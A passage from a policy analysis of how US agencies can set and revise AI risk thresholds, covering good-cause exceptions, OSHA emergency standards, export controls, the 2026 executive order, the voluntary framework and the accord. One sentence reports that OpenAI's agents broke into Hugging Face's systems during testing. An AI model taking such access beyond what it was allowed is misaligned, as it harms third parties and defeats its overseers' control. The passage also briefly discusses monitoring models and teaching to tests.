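Critics reply that an agency's opinion of its own rule is different from a court's judgment. Hart-Curran and Kranz accept that comment is pointless when a court has struck down an entire rule or Congress has vetoed it, because the agency then has no choice to make. But they argue that when the agency has changed its mind about the law, it can often repair the rule instead of repealing it, and comments could help it choose. They also point out that *Loper Bright*, the first decision on the White House list, governs how courts read statutes and leaves earlier rulings that upheld agency rules in place. In Bloomberg Government's *Trump Agencies Lean Into Shortcuts for Public Comment Process*, the law professor Sharmila Murthy accuses the administration of trying to reshape rulemaking "by fiat."

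The critics have the better legal argument. An appeals court held in 1982 that whether a regulation is defective is a question worth public comment, and a merely reasonable chance of winning means the question is still open. EPA's rules for coke ovens, which make fuel for steelmaking, also support the critics' view that comments prevent mistakes. In July 2025 EPA delayed emissions deadlines for these plants without prior comment because it considered the deadlines infeasible. Later that year it withdrew the delay after deciding that the plants faced no serious immediate difficulty.

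It is less clear that agencies are skipping comment more often. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, found that the administration issued about 31% of its final rules without notice and comment between January 20 and July 31, 2025. That is no higher than GAO's figures for 2003 through 2010, which were 35% for major rules and 44% for the rest, though the two counts may use different definitions. The change is mainly in the justification, the theory that a rule's illegality is good cause to skip comment, and Hart-Curran and Kranz found few agencies relying on it.

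Agencies have also stopped seeking comment that they used to seek voluntarily. The APA exempts rules on public property, loans, grants, benefits and contracts, but in 1971 the department that is now Health and Human Services (HHS) promised to seek comment on them anyway and to use the good-cause exception "sparingly." HHS ended that promise in its *Policy on Adhering to the Text of the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025), arguing that it went beyond the statute, cost money and made the department slower to adapt. The Labor Department ended a similar policy in July 2025 (FRTracker, *Rescinding Unnecessary Notice and Comment Procedures*, 2025). The Small Business Administration did the same in August 2026, according to *SBA Publishes Final Rule Eliminating Long-Standing Notice and Comment Procedures* (Tompkins, Freund and colleagues, 2026). HHS has a stronger legal basis here than the White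 House has on repeals, because the exemption is in the text of the Act. An agency could probably use the exemption to change an AI risk threshold without comment if the threshold applied only as a condition of federal research grants, but not if it bound every developer.

The Justice Department relied on two other exceptions when it issued its immigration appeals rule without prior comment. The rule required the Board of Immigration Appeals to dismiss every appeal by an individual unless a majority of its members voted within ten days to hear the case. The department argued that the rule was exempt because it concerned agency procedure and involved foreign affairs. In *Amica Center for Immigrant Rights v. Executive Office for Immigration Review* (2026), Judge Randolph Moss of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected both arguments. He found that the change affected people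 outside the government too much to count as procedure, and that the foreign affairs argument would exempt almost any immigration rule. He canceled the parts that should have gone through public comment and left others in place, including one on when each side files its written arguments.

Moss ruled on March 8, the day before the rule was to take effect and nine days after the department refused to postpone it. The government appealed in May. *New BIA Procedural Rules* (Sury, 2026) reported in June that several provisions were still not in effect. The department therefore gained no time on the most important parts of its rule, and never had the chance to correct the defect by issuing a later final rule. A rule that imposed costs on AI developers could fail just as quickly, since they can afford to sue the day it is published.

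### A dangerous capability in a released model

Suppose a company releases a model, and three weeks later outside testers show that it can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. The agency wants developers to test all comparable models for this ability before release. It would issue an interim final rule, and its natural grounds for skipping prior comment would be that comment is impracticable and contrary to the public interest.

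A court would probably uphold the rule if the agency published it within about two months and relied on documented tests. The harm need not have happened yet. Unlike the aviation officials in Hawaii, the agency would have no deaths to point to, but *Biden v. Missouri* involved a surge in COVID-19 cases that was only anticipated. The agency would also have to explain why a few months' delay would matter. If the company had already published the model's weights, no rule could recall them. The agency could better argue that other developers would soon release models with the same ability, and the lags of three to seven months for open-weight models would be good evidence of that.

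A narrow rule would also be easier to justify than a broad one. Evidence that models have a dangerous skill would directly support requiring tests for that skill. It would give less support for lowering a general compute threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations, because the lower threshold would cover many models that nobody had shown to be dangerous.

### Progress that everyone foresaw

An agency might instead know for two years that ordinary progress will make its threshold obsolete, do nothing, and then claim that comment is impracticable once dozens of dangerous models fall below the threshold. The danger may be just as serious as in the previous case, but a court would probably reject the claim because the agency's own delay created the urgency. Challengers could use published forecasts, such as the trends in capability and task length from Epoch AI and METR, to show that officials had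 time to act.

An agency can sometimes skip prior public comment even when the emergency was foreseeable. Health officials knew in 2021 that COVID-19 cases might surge in winter, and the Supreme Court still accepted the rule they issued without it. The justification depends mainly on whether the agency could have finished an ordinary rulemaking after it had enough evidence to act and before the harm was expected. If AI progress suddenly ran a year ahead of forecasts, an agency that had already begun an ordinary rule would have a reasonable case for issuing an interim one.

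An agency's case for issuing an interim rule without prior public comment would be stronger if the rule were temporary and rested on evidence the agency had already gathered. In a 1987 case about electricity regulation, a court found good cause based on these two facts and other considerations, though neither fact was enough alone. An agency that expects rapid progress in AI should therefore start the ordinary rulemaking early and keep an interim rule as a backup.

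### A number that follows a formula

Suppose instead that Congress sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and tells the agency to multiply it each January by the past year's growth in a named government index of chip supply. If the index grew 2.5-fold, the new threshold would be 2.5 × 10^26. Comment would be unnecessary because anyone with the statute and the index would calculate the same threshold, and no comment could lawfully change it. The Labor Department claimed good cause for a similar update in 2016, a major rule that raised its civil penalties to catch up with inflation.

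A court would very likely accept this as long as the agency had no discretion, even if the new number affected billions of dollars of investment. If the statute required the agency only to "reflect growth in computing power", officials would have to choose an index and decide how to treat more efficient chips. Developers could reasonably dispute both choices, so the agency would need to seek comment on its method at least once. If the method then became part of a binding rule, later updates would be simple arithmetic, and the agency could make them without seeking comment.

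## Emergency and national-security powers

An agency that claims good cause is still using the ordinary rulemaking procedure and has to justify each step it skips. A few statutes replace that procedure altogether. An agency acting under one of them doesn't have to show that public comment was impracticable, only that it met the statute's conditions and stayed within the subject the statute covers. Congress has given such emergency powers to particular regulators, and broader national-security powers over trade and industry to the President and the Commerce Department.

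### OSHA's emergency temporary standards

OSHA's founding statute of 1970 lets it publish an emergency temporary standard that binds employers immediately, with no notice, comment or hearing. OSHA must first determine that employees face "grave danger" from toxic substances, harmful agents or new hazards, and that the standard is necessary to protect them. The emergency standard also serves as the proposal for a permanent standard, which OSHA must finish within six months.

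Neither Congress nor the courts have clearly defined "grave danger," according to the Congressional Research Service's *Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA)* (2022). In 1984, an appeals court wrote that OSHA should decide how grave a danger is, but it still threw out the agency's emergency standard for asbestos. OSHA had claimed that exposure during the standard's six-month term would eventually kill 80 workers, and the judges found too little support for that number. They also doubted that the standard was necessary, because OSHA already had rules on respirators.

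Voluntary action by companies can also make an emergency standard look unnecessary. In 2006 two unions asked for one on diacetyl, a butter flavoring that researchers had linked to severe lung disease in workers. OSHA later told GAO that it might have been able to prove grave danger, but that food companies were already reducing or removing the chemical.

An AI agency with the same power would struggle with both tests. Suppose it estimated a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of an AI-assisted attack that kills 100,000 people. The expected toll over six months would be 50 deaths, not far from OSHA's 80. But the evidence would be much weaker, because researchers can't study past attacks the way they have studied asbestos workers. Developers could also argue that they already test their models for dangerous skills.

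OSHA has issued only 11 emergency standards, and they have done badly in court.

| Outcome | Emergency standards |
|---|---|
| Nobody sued | Asbestos (1971), vinyl chloride (1974), the pesticide DBCP (1977) |
| Court refused to suspend it | Acrylonitrile (1978) |
| Court canceled part of it | Fourteen carcinogens (1973) |
| Court suspended or canceled all of it | Organophosphorus pesticides (1973), diving (1976), benzene (1977), asbestos (1983), COVID-19 vaccination and testing (2021) |
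| OSHA withdrew it during a lawsuit | COVID-19 in health care (2021) |

Courts ruled on seven of OSHA's emergency standards and upheld only one in full. Employers presumably challenged the standards they thought were weakest, so the next one might have a better than one-in-seven chance of surviving. But after losing the asbestos case, OSHA did not use the power again until 2021.

The six-month limit has become harder to meet over time. For five of the emergency standards from the 1970s, OSHA finished a permanent version within a year. The one for acrylonitrile, a chemical used in plastics, took 259 days. OSHA now estimates that a permanent standard takes 26 to 63 months from the proposal. It published its COVID-19 emergency standard for health care on June 21, 2021, and withdrew nearly all of it 189 days later, on December 27, because the six months had passed and no permanent standard was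 ready. It kept only the record-keeping and reporting duties, which rested on another section of the statute that has no time limit.

No court has decided whether OSHA could extend an emergency standard, but the agency can amend one without the ordinary procedure. In a 1974 ruling about pesticides, a court reasoned that the full procedure could easily use up the standard's six months. An AI agency with a similar power could therefore correct a badly chosen emergency threshold as quickly as it had set it. An agency relying on good cause can't count on being able to do that.

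### The vaccine-or-test standard

OSHA's best-known emergency standard required employers with at least 100 employees to make sure workers either were vaccinated against COVID-19 or took a weekly test and wore a mask. It covered about 84 million people.

| Date | Event | Days from publication |
|---|---|---|
| September 9, 2021 | President Biden announces the plan | −57 |
| November 5 | OSHA publishes the standard | 0 |
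| November 6 | An appeals court in New Orleans suspends it | 1 |
| December 17 | An appeals court in Cincinnati, chosen by lot to hear all the lawsuits, lifts the suspension | 42 |
| January 10, 2022 | First day on which OSHA planned to penalize employers | 66 |
| January 13 | The Supreme Court suspends the standard again | 69 |
| January 25 | OSHA withdraws it | 81 |

OSHA took up to 57 days to write the standard, even though it had no comments to answer. That is fast for an agency whose standards take nearly eight years on average. But the standard was in force for only 28 of its first 69 days, and OSHA could penalize employers on only about three of those days. OSHA had delayed penalties under the testing requirement until February 9, so they never began.

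In *National Federation of Independent Business v. OSHA* (2022), the U.S. Supreme Court's unsigned majority opinion applied the major questions doctrine and found that Congress had not clearly authorized a measure as broad as OSHA's emergency COVID-19 standard. The statute covers workplace hazards, and people also catch COVID-19 at home, at school and at sporting events. The majority said OSHA could still regulate risks specific to certain jobs, such as those of researchers who handle the virus. It expressed no view on whether COVID-19 was a grave danger or whether the standard was necessary.

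Breyer, Sotomayor and Kagan (2022), dissenting in *National Federation of Independent Business v. Department of Labor*, replied that nothing in the statute excludes hazards that also exist outside work. OSHA has long regulated fire and unsafe drinking water, for example, which endanger people everywhere. They also pointed to the harm of delay. OSHA had estimated that the standard would save more than 6,500 lives in six months, and daily new COVID-19 cases had risen from about 71,000 when it was published to about 751,000 by January 10.

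The dissenters' reading fits the statute's words better, but agencies have to plan according to the majority's. OSHA might be able to use its emergency power to protect people who work inside an AI laboratory, but it could not use that power against a model that helps an outsider make a virus, because that danger, however grave, is not a workplace hazard.

### Two AI rules from the Commerce Department

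In late 2024 and early 2025, the Commerce Department used a slow process for one AI rule and a fast process for another. Neither rule's main requirements ever became binding.

On September 11, 2024, about ten months after President Biden's order on AI, Commerce proposed that developers report every quarter on training runs above 10^26 operations. The reports would have covered their safety tests and how they protected their model weights. The proposal relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the President some control over industry for national defense. Regulations under this Act are exempt from section 553, but the Act itself normally requires at least 30 days for comment, and Commerce allowed 30. Commerce had not issued a final rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, and none followed.

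The other rule covered exports. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most rules made under it from notice and comment and from the APA's provisions on judicial review. Commerce could therefore issue the AI Diffusion rule as an interim final rule, without first proposing it, on January 15, 2025, five days before President Biden left office. The rule set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced AI chips. It would also have imposed the first export controls on AI model weights, according to the law firm Steptoe. The threshold for those controls was again 10^26 operations, and the rule exempted models whose weights were already public. Exporters had until May 15 to comply with most of the rule, and comments were due the same day, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

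On May 13, 2025, two days before the compliance deadline for the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department told its enforcement officers not to enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the department's export controls, said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the rule would have burdened companies and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

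| | Reporting proposal | AI Diffusion rule |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Defense Production Act | Export Control Reform Act |
| Published | September 11, 2024 | January 15, 2025 |
| Comment period | 30 days, before any duty | 120 days, after publication |
| What ended it | Trump revoked the underlying order | Commerce declined to enforce it |
| Days from publication to that point | 131 | 118 |

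Commerce issued a rule through the fast route but not through the slow one. A change of president stopped both within about four months of publication. If Commerce had finished the reporting rule in time, the new administration would have needed a new rulemaking to repeal it. But the administration could have announced in a press release that it would not enforce the rule, as it did with the Diffusion rule. Ordinary procedure would have offered some protection, though perhaps not much.

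Formally removing the Diffusion rule took far longer than abandoning it. Commerce sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26, 2026, and withdrew it 15 days later, according to the blog post *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). GAO decided that the order not to enforce the Diffusion rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress under the Congressional Review Act. According to Pillsbury, Commerce had not submitted it.

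Meanwhile, companies had to work out which requirements still applied. On May 31, 2026, more than a year after the announcement, Commerce clarified that an older license requirement remained fully in force. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, that requirement dates from 2023 and covers chips sent to the foreign offices of Chinese companies. Commerce removed most of the Diffusion rule, including the control on model weights, on November 19, 2026, 555 days after it stopped enforcing the rule.

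### Export controls in 2026

The interim final rule that removed it also set a new compute threshold. A company needs a license to export advanced chips if it knows that a data center will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. Roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach that threshold. The rule also requires licenses to ship these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.

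Commerce released the rule on November 15, and it took effect on November 19. Comments are due by January 19, 2027. Data centers that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a license. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). It was the government's first policy response to a scandal involving Nvidia's former chief executive, according to Dille's *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (2026).

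Officials put a numerical AI threshold into force four days after the public first saw the text. This is the best recent evidence that agencies can act faster than legislatures, the second premise of the agility claim. But companies must comply before anyone has answered their questions about the threshold. The law firm Morrison Foerster advises them to comment on the threshold and on how to add up computing power across "linked data centers." A threshold on training compute would raise similar counting problems.

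Commerce can use the same power to loosen controls just as quickly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a final rule of January 15, 2026, replaced the presumption that Commerce would refuse licenses to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China with case-by-case review. Two months earlier, the bureau's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended a rule that had extended export restrictions to companies owned by firms on Commerce's blacklists. That rule had been in effect for six weeks.

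A developer deciding whether to spend money on compliance has to consider this record. If a threshold can disappear within months, waiting may be cheaper than preparing, and a rule that companies don't expect to last offers little protection while it is in force.

### Which powers could reach a domestic threshold

Most proposed AI risk thresholds would bind American developers at home. None of these powers clearly allows that.

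| Power | What it covers | Emergency needed? | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA emergency standard | Workplace hazards | Yes, grave danger to employees | Six months to replace it |
| Export Control Reform Act | Exports, including technology shared with foreigners | No | None |
| Defense Production Act | Industrial supply for national defense, and information about it | No, for most powers | Most of the Act lapses unless Congress renews it |
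| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Transactions involving foreign countries or their nationals | Yes, a threat largely from abroad | One year unless the President renews the emergency |

Export controls are the fastest of these powers and the easiest to keep in place, but they apply when a model or chip leaves the country or reaches a foreign national. Commerce could probably restore a 10^26 threshold for sending closed model weights abroad, but it could not use that rule to make a developer test a model before offering it to US customers.

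Once the President declares a national emergency, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 allows sweeping limits on dealings with foreigners, and agencies usually write the rules without first seeking public comment. The government could use the act to cut off a foreign AI company's access to American computing services, but the act would generally not cover a purely American company that trains a model for American users.

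The Defense Production Act comes closest. It allows the government to compel companies to provide information, which is why the 2023 order and the 2024 proposal used it. Mark and Scher think a generous reading might also let officials make cloud companies prioritize customers the government has vetted. But they argue that the Act exists to secure supplies, not to restrict products. For instance, it lets the President stop people from hoarding scarce materials. Advanced chips might count as scarce, but model weights can't, because anyone who has them can copy them. They conclude that using the Act to control which models developers release would probably fail in court without new legislation.

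The Defense Production Act seems better suited to requiring reports from AI developers than to restricting their models. An agency could plausibly use the Act to set a threshold for reporting training runs and safety tests, and to move it after 30 days of comment plus the time needed to write the change. Even this is uncertain, because critics argued that the 2023 executive order on AI stretched the Act, and nobody tested the question in court. Officials could learn about a dangerous model from these reports, but they would need some other power to stop its release.

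Congress could create an emergency power for AI, as some pending bills propose, and OSHA's history suggests how to draft it. The statute would have to define the danger broadly enough to cover harm to the general public, since OSHA lost its largest case on that point. It should also let the agency amend an emergency threshold without starting the process over.

The time limit needs the most care. Six months might be just long enough to replace an emergency change to an existing threshold with a simple permanent amendment, but a first threshold would take longer to replace. The rules in GAO's 16 case studies took an average of 1.6 years to go from proposal to final rule, so a six-month emergency threshold would typically expire more than a year before its replacement was ready. A two-year limit would cover the average case, but a mistaken threshold could also stay in force longer if the agency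 failed to correct it.

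## Executive orders and voluntary agreements with AI companies in 2026

In 2026 the Trump administration dealt with frontier AI developers mainly through an executive order, informal requests and voluntary agreements. It wrote no rule on how they must test or release models in the United States, so the year is a good test of how fast the executive branch can move without rulemaking. Day counts in the table start from June 2, when President Trump signed the order.

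| Date | Step | Day | Whom it legally binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2 | Trump signs the order | 0 | Federal officials |
| June 12 | Commerce puts export controls on two Anthropic models | 10 | Anthropic |
| June 26 | OpenAI limits the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request | 24 | Nobody |
| July 8 | Axios reports that OpenAI may launch it broadly | 36 | Nobody |
| August 3 | An official confirms that the testing framework is final | 62 | No company, unless it agrees to take part |
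| September 29 | Six companies sign a safety accord | 119 | Nobody |
| December 3 | The companies and a White House task force set deadlines | 184 | Nobody |
| December 31 | Deadline for hiring outside auditors | 212 | Nobody |
| January 31, 2027 | Deadline for minimum control standards | 243 | Nobody |

### The June order

Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model had unusual hacking abilities led to the order. A draft asked developers to share models with the government at least 90 days before public release, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Trump had planned to sign a broader version on May 21 but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects" of it. The delay reportedly followed calls from his former AI czar, David Sacks, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). Twelve days later he signed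 an order that asked for 30 days instead of 90. In a rulemaking, these objections would probably have appeared in public comments, and the agency would have had to answer them.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified set of tests for AI models' hacking ability and design a voluntary framework for early government access. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models." Under the framework, developers could give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners," which the government would help choose.

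The NSA's line is an unusually agile AI risk threshold. It depends on what a model can do rather than on its training compute, and the NSA can move it without a proposal, comments or a published explanation. This supports the agility claim's second premise, that agencies can change thresholds faster than legislatures. But outsiders can't check whether the NSA has updated the threshold or chosen it well, so it provides almost no evidence for or against the third premise, that faster change gives better thresholds.

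The administration did not have to follow the rulemaking steps in the Administrative Procedure Act. The Supreme Court held in 1992 that the President is not an agency under the Act, so he can sign an order without giving public notice or taking comments. The Act does apply to the agencies that carried out the order, but section 553 requires them to take comments only on rules that bind the public. Companies are free to ignore a voluntary framework, so the agencies did not have to take comments on it.

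A developer that declines to share a model therefore breaks no law. By its own terms, the order also does not authorize mandatory licensing. The administration could not lawfully have imposed licensing without a statute, according to Just Security, which expects that courts would quickly have blocked any attempt. The order creates no enforceable rights, so a developer could not sue to enforce the 30-day limit if officials kept its model for 45 days. The main concern in the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is instead that major developers might refuse to take part and leave gaps in coverage.

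### Export controls and the GPT-5.6 launch

Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026) describes the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. It ended all public access, presumably because Anthropic could not check every user's nationality. Export controls can therefore have a much larger effect inside the United States than their legal scope suggests.

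Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. The government reportedly allowed a broad launch 12 days later. Accounts differ on who chose the first users. OpenAI said it had told the government which partners were taking part, while PYMNTS, a business news site, reported that the administration had approved them. Requiring the government's approval would be much more restrictive than requiring a company to tell it who has the model.

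In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, Adam Conner collects these events and argues that no single step amounts to licensing but that together they do, because every developer saw what happened to Anthropic. This view extends beyond the administration's opponents on the left. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached the same conclusion on the day of OpenAI's limited launch.

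The White House denied conducting oversight of AI models in a social media post quoted in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026). Daily, Halse and colleagues were writing on June 3, before the export controls and GPT-5.6, so the denial is weak evidence about what officials did afterwards.

Conner's description fits the GPT-5.6 launch well, since the company held back the product until officials were satisfied. It is less clear that it fits the whole year, because his main evidence concerns two companies over 26 days. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, described the process as "opaque, almost vibes-based." That may be more accurate than calling it a system, since a licensing law would at least specify what an applicant had to prove.

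### The framework that nobody published

On August 3, two days after the order's deadline, an official confirmed to CBS News that the framework was final (*Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). The White House briefed companies the next day. This was much faster than rulemaking, which would probably take two and a half to four and a half years to set a first AI risk threshold. At METR's recent doubling time, the length of tasks that AI models can finish grows by a factor of about 1.4 in 62 days.

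Anthropic, OpenAI and Google gave feedback on a draft of the framework, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The public had no chance to comment, and the White House does not plan to release the text. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes that the order never required it to. Even the companies involved are essentially working from memory, according to another Axios *Scoop* (2026).

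Outsiders know about the framework only from leaks. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it covers only models that are closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and present a national-security risk, but that it doesn't clearly define the last two criteria. During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and even the developer's employees have limited use of it. Various officials conduct the review, so no single agency is responsible for the result.

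The framework leaves out open-weight models, including Chinese ones. A source in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said it relies on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces," and that China doesn't care about that. A binding American rule would also be hard to enforce against Chinese developers, so this gap is only partly a weakness of voluntary terms.

The framework also reportedly has no process for companies to publicly report real-world incidents that unreleased models cause. This omission is harder to excuse because OpenAI's agents had already broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during tests of an unreleased model. Public commenters would very likely have pointed out the gap.

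Some smaller developers worry that customers will prefer "government-approved" models, and companies with open-weight models don't know whether they could submit one. Semafor reported that officials told companies a public event promoting the framework would follow, and that some in the industry were concerned that firms outside the briefing would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Secrecy could therefore reduce participation in the voluntary scheme.

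In October, ten weeks after the briefing, Conner (2026) was still asking, in the article *The Many Open Questions* for the legal publication Lawfare, which models the framework covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. An agency that published a rule would have had to specify in the text which models it covered.

### The September accord and its deadlines

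On September 29, Trump and executives from six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the later commitments list as SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, including whether it hacks other systems
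- an internal team that checks that these controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems

The accord has no enforcement mechanism. Trump called it "morally binding." Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as "police yourselves." Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but told reporters it was only "a start." The text mentions that laws or regulations might eventually make sense.

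It also had no dates. Within a week, Trump announced a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The task force met the companies on December 3, 65 days after the signing, and agreed on deadlines. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026), each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a board committee meeting.

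These commitments are modest. A company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, and there is no deadline for finishing the audit. Each company also writes its own minimum standards. The 124 days between the accord and those standards are almost enough time for the task length METR measures to double, so even this informal route is not fast compared with the technology.

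A company that misses a date breaks no rule and faces no penalty under the accord. The Federal Trade Commission might be able to act, since it can treat a broken public promise as deception. It has done this with privacy policies, but a case over a company's failure to provide a promised AI auditor would be new, and the promise to "aim" for a board meeting is probably too vague to break. The company is more likely to face bad publicity and lose the government's goodwill.

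### The cryptography findings

The government's fastest response of the year came in December. While testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI had each found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and they told the US government before the public. On December 2, the NSA urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption standards, as The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). The companies announced the findings three days later without naming the algorithms. The government's full response time depends on how long before the NSA's warning the companies first told it about the weaknesses.

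The New York Times reported that the NSA had also asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) did not announce a pause. It said the companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping develop new attacks.

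This is the strongest argument for acting informally. A notice asking for comments on the weaknesses would have helped attackers, and agencies could not have written a rule in time. But the government could respond quickly only because two companies chose to report what they had found. A standing legal duty to report would have allowed an equally quick response and also covered a developer that preferred to keep quiet. The request to pause is also not binding, and other laboratories may find the same weaknesses.

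### What the government gave up for speed

Secrecy had a clear purpose in the cryptography case but is much harder to defend for the framework as a whole. "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work," the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation said of the framework. The White House could publish the procedure, the time limits and the definition of a covered model, while the NSA kept its test questions classified so that developers couldn't train models to pass them.

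Unpublished terms also make it hard to tell whether officials treat companies equally, because a company that suspects favoritism toward a rival has no published standard to compare the decision with. Conner imagines an administration secretly choosing the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaving out the Democratic National Committee. He offers no evidence that this has happened.

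Courts offer little help, because a company that agrees to a request has no order to challenge, and most export controls are exempt from the APA's provisions on judicial review. Judges can treat supposedly voluntary guidance as a rule if an agency enforces it like one, but someone would have to sue, and the developers with the best claims are those that most need the government's goodwill. Conner wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily if it discloses the restriction and a court can review it. The executive branch could still act nearly as fast, because the review could come after the restriction took effect.

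### The case for voluntary terms

Supporters think a cooperative approach suits a technology that changes faster than anyone can write detailed rules for it. Vice President JD Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technological progress had "rendered obsolete" the legislative ideas in an earlier House report on AI (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The accord contains no compute threshold, so it can't go out of date the way a threshold of 10^26 operations can.

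The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that developers could agree to share any model with materially new capabilities a few weeks before release, which would need no new law. Anthropic and OpenAI have let the Commerce Department's AI testing center evaluate models before release since 2024. The institute also warns that a mandatory checkpoint would become a political tool for later administrations. This is a serious worry, but the events of June suggest that it remains even without a licensing law. That month, officials used export controls to take one model away from the public and an informal request to delay another, even though the official policy was voluntary.

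Rapid change is also a better argument for flexible terms than for voluntary ones. A statute could require every frontier developer to hire an independent auditor and let the auditor choose tests that fit the latest models. Its terms would adapt as easily as the accord's and would also bind companies that didn't want an audit.

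## Court challenges that delay or cancel rules

A binding rule, unlike the voluntary terms of 2026, gives an unwilling company something to challenge in court. The agility claim's fourth premise is that courts will let an agency's changes stand. A court can strike down a rule or suspend it for years while it considers the case. Because AI changes so fast, a long suspension can do nearly as much damage as striking the rule down.

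### What a court can do to a rule

| Court's action | Effect | What challengers must show | Who gets relief | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay under section 705 of the APA | Postpones the rule during the lawsuit | They will probably win, and waiting would do them irreparable harm | Often everyone, though courts disagree | Within weeks or months |
| Preliminary injunction | Forbids the agency to enforce the rule during the lawsuit | Much the same as for a stay | Usually only the challengers | Within weeks or months |
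| Universal injunction | Forbids the agency to enforce the rule against anyone | The usual grounds for an injunction and, since 2025, that a narrower order would not fully protect them | Everyone | Early or at final judgment |
| Vacatur under section 706 | Cancels the rule | The rule is unlawful | Everyone | At final judgment |
| Return without vacatur | Makes the agency repair the rule, which stays in force | The rule is unlawful | Nobody immediately | At final judgment |

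A court can vacate a rule, which removes its legal force, or issue an injunction, which gives orders to people, as the Congressional Research Service's *"Set Aside" and Vacatur Under the Administrative Procedure Act* (2025) explains. Vacatur is also easier to win at the end of a case, because challengers usually need to prove only that the rule is unlawful. To get a permanent injunction, they must also prove that no other remedy would cure their harm and that the order would serve the public interest.

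Suppose an agency sets an AI risk threshold of 10^26 operations that covers eight developers, and one of them sues. An ordinary preliminary injunction would free only that developer from the rule, while vacatur would free all eight. A stay might do either, because section 705 lets a court postpone a rule's effective date but doesn't specify for whom, as Dlugoleski (2026) points out in an article for the conservation group Defenders of Wildlife.

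If a court sent the rule back to the agency without canceling it (remand without vacatur), the rule would still bind all eight. Courts tend to do this when the agency can probably fix the defect and canceling the rule would be disruptive. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the practice is legal, but lower courts generally accept it in limited circumstances. This remedy would suit a threshold that was sensible but badly explained, since developers would keep testing their models while the agency wrote a better explanation.

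### Trump v. CASA and what followed

On June 27, 2025, in *Trump v. CASA*, six Supreme Court justices sharply limited universal injunctions. Several judges had blocked President Trump's birthright citizenship order nationwide. The majority held that the Judiciary Act of 1789, which gives federal courts their general power to issue injunctions, probably doesn't let them protect people who have not sued, unless that is necessary to give the plaintiffs complete relief. It did not rule on the citizenship order itself.

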